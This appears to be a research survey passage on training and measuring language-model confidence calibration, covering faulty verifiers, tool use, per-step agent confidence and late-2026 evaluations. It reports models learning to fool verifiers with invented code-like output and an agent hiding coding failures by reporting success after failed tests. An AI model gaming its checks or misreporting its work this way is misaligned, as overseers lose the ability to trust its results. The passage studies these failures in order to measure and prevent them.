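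### When the model learns to fool the verifier

Random verifier errors give a model nothing to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built different kinds of errors into a verifier for decimal sums to see what a model would learn from each.

- Random mistakes slowed training but hardly affected the final accuracy.
- When the verifier rejected right answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier.
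- When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass.
- When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the model began writing code-like text with invented results, and accuracy collapsed.

In the last case, Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. The word "Certainly" did less harm, with a final accuracy of 64.3%, because the model could add it to otherwise sound reasoning.

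The initial error rate did not predict whether a stall or a collapse would follow. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides only made accuracy stall, despite the higher error rate.

Egashira and colleagues did not train confidence. If they had added a calibration reward, the formula implies that a model that had learned the "python" trick would earn the most reward by reporting confidence close to 1, because it passes almost every time. Its ECE would then be near 0 when measured with the faulty verifier, but about 0.99 when measured against the true answers, because its answers are almost always wrong. Only a better check can reveal the miscalibration, so a calibration result is more convincing when the evaluation uses a stricter verifier than the training did.

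A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers is not always safer to use in training. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained a language model specially for verification. It judged stored answers better than the original, but the model under training learned to fool it, and the best average accuracy was only 55.6%. Meaningless patterns such as garbled text often fooled verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, but less often fooled those that gave a direct verdict.

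### Search and code affect confidence differently

Using tools gives a model further reasons to be overconfident or underconfident. To test whether this depends on the tool, Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a tool it was only prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

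| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Running code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Running code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a search nearly always returns something, and text that shares words with the question can look like support for an answer. Code can fail with an error message, which shows that something went wrong.

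The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because only the factual questions used search and only the mathematics used code. The model was also so confident about mathematics without a tool that its confidence could hardly have risen. Running code reduced overconfidence, but the model's confidence in wrong answers was still far too high, at 0.87.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with their margin-separated reward, which always scores right answers higher than wrong ones. The table shows accuracy, ECE and AUROC on 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training.

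| Model | Outcome reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7%, 0.44, 0.78 | 40.9%, 0.15, 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2%, 0.29, 0.87 | 41.8%, 0.11, 0.93 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no change in accuracy, and AUROC rose. Surprisingly, ECE was lower on these new questions than on the Natural Questions used in training, where it was 0.24–0.30. This may be because a failed search is easier to recognize when the question is obscure. Xuan and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live web search, although the agents had trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia.

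The same reward improved calibration less in an agent that solved mathematics problems with code. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.69 to 0.52 on AIME 2025. All these agents had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Why one final number is not enough

In these experiments, the agent states its confidence once, at the end. That can help someone decide whether to accept the result, but not when to step in. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file at step 3 of a 20-step task and finishes with a confidence of 0.3. From that number, a person can't tell whether the mistake could have been noticed at step 3, before much work was wasted, or only after the final test. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for reading an agent's confidence only from its last action.

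Asking an agent for the chance that each step is correct doesn't directly give the chance that the whole task succeeds. Multiplying the step probabilities works only if errors are independent and can't be corrected. In that case, a task that needs ten correct steps, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 60% chance of success. But an agent that misunderstands the task may make related errors at every step, and an agent that notices a failed command can try again. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates calibration about the current step from calibration about the whole task, and notes that a task can still succeed after a failed step if the agent recovers.

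Different ways of summarizing an agent's step confidences can also give different results. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last, average and lowest confidence. For an agent that states 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The lowest is the best guide if one bad step ruins the task, but the last is better if the agent found and fixed the problem.

A more direct target is the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. If an agent reports this accurately at every step, a sudden fall from 0.8 to 0.3 shows when the risk became visible. The estimate should also have no predictable trend. For example, if it is 0.8 now, the next observation might raise it to 0.9 four times in five and lower it to 0.4 one time in five, which averages 0.8. An agent whose confidence regularly drifts downwards was too confident at the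 start.

### Training confidence at every step

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on this target. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed. The reward was based on how well each estimate matched the attempt's final result, usually measured by the Brier score, so the individual steps didn't need to be checked separately.

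The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table compares the untrained agent with agents trained with four versions of the reward. None of the versions noticeably changed the share of tasks completed, which stayed at about 20%.

| Measure | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
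| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Most of the large fall in ECE, and of the improvement in Brier score, could come from the agent learning an average, as Hathidara acknowledges. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belong to successful ones. An agent that always stated a confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. The AUROC on early steps is better evidence that the agent learned something about particular tasks.

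One version of the reward also encourages some overconfidence. It adds a small bonus for confidence near 0.5, to keep the agent from always stating 0 or 1. With this bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. At a success rate of 5.7%, that is 0.18, which is 0.13 too high. The measured ECE for this version was 0.115, so the bonus could account for nearly all of it.

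An agent's confidence can also seem to predict success when it only tracks the number of steps taken. On ALFWorld, step count predicted success over whole attempts better than the agent's confidence did, because a long attempt has probably failed. In the first three steps, step count predicts success no better than chance, so results from those steps are more informative.

On ALFWorld, the agent learned to recognize, often at the first step, tasks it would probably fail. It did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In effect, it mainly learned each task's pass rate. This can help a controller decide which tasks to hand over at the start, but not when to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

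Results on a second set of text games, TextWorld, were somewhat better. The AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the full attempt.

The training signal may be part of the reason. Every step of a failed attempt gets the same mark, including sound steps before the mistake. Distinguishing the sound steps from the mistake takes many attempts, including some that start with the same steps and then succeed. If all six attempts at a task fail, the agent learns to lower its confidence for that task but gets no evidence about where any attempt went wrong.

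### Confident errors in the models of late 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have trained its current models on a calibration reward, so the behavior of those models is not a test of the method. Developers and outside testers do measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know", and whether it reports its failures.

*Behold Mythos!* describes an independent test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model ranked first for accuracy and on an overall index that also penalizes invented answers, but only 15th for how often it avoids a wrong answer by refusing or admitting ignorance. A model can lead such an index by answering more questions correctly, even if it never abstains. Suppose model A gets 65 of 100 questions right and 35 wrong, while model B gets 40 right, 20 wrong and abstains on 40. If each error cancels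 one right answer, model A scores 30 and model B scores 20.

These results do not cover Anthropic's latest model, announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which may abstain at a different rate.

OpenAI's published tests put more weight on honesty about failed work. The hallucination chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains one evaluation, based on cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether known problems have improved, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often the model is wrong at a given level of confidence. The same document has separate tests of deception about coding work and of behavior when a search tool is broken.

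The New Stack reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, according to Owen (2026) in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*. Owen notes that the headline omits the comparison model, so the figure gives little idea of how common the problem is.

An agent that reports success after seeing its tests fail is hiding a failure rather than misjudging a risk, because it already has reason to doubt the result. A calibration reward would penalize that report if the verifier ran the tests itself. If the verifier relied on the agent's account, the false report would earn the reward for a confident right answer, and training would reinforce it.
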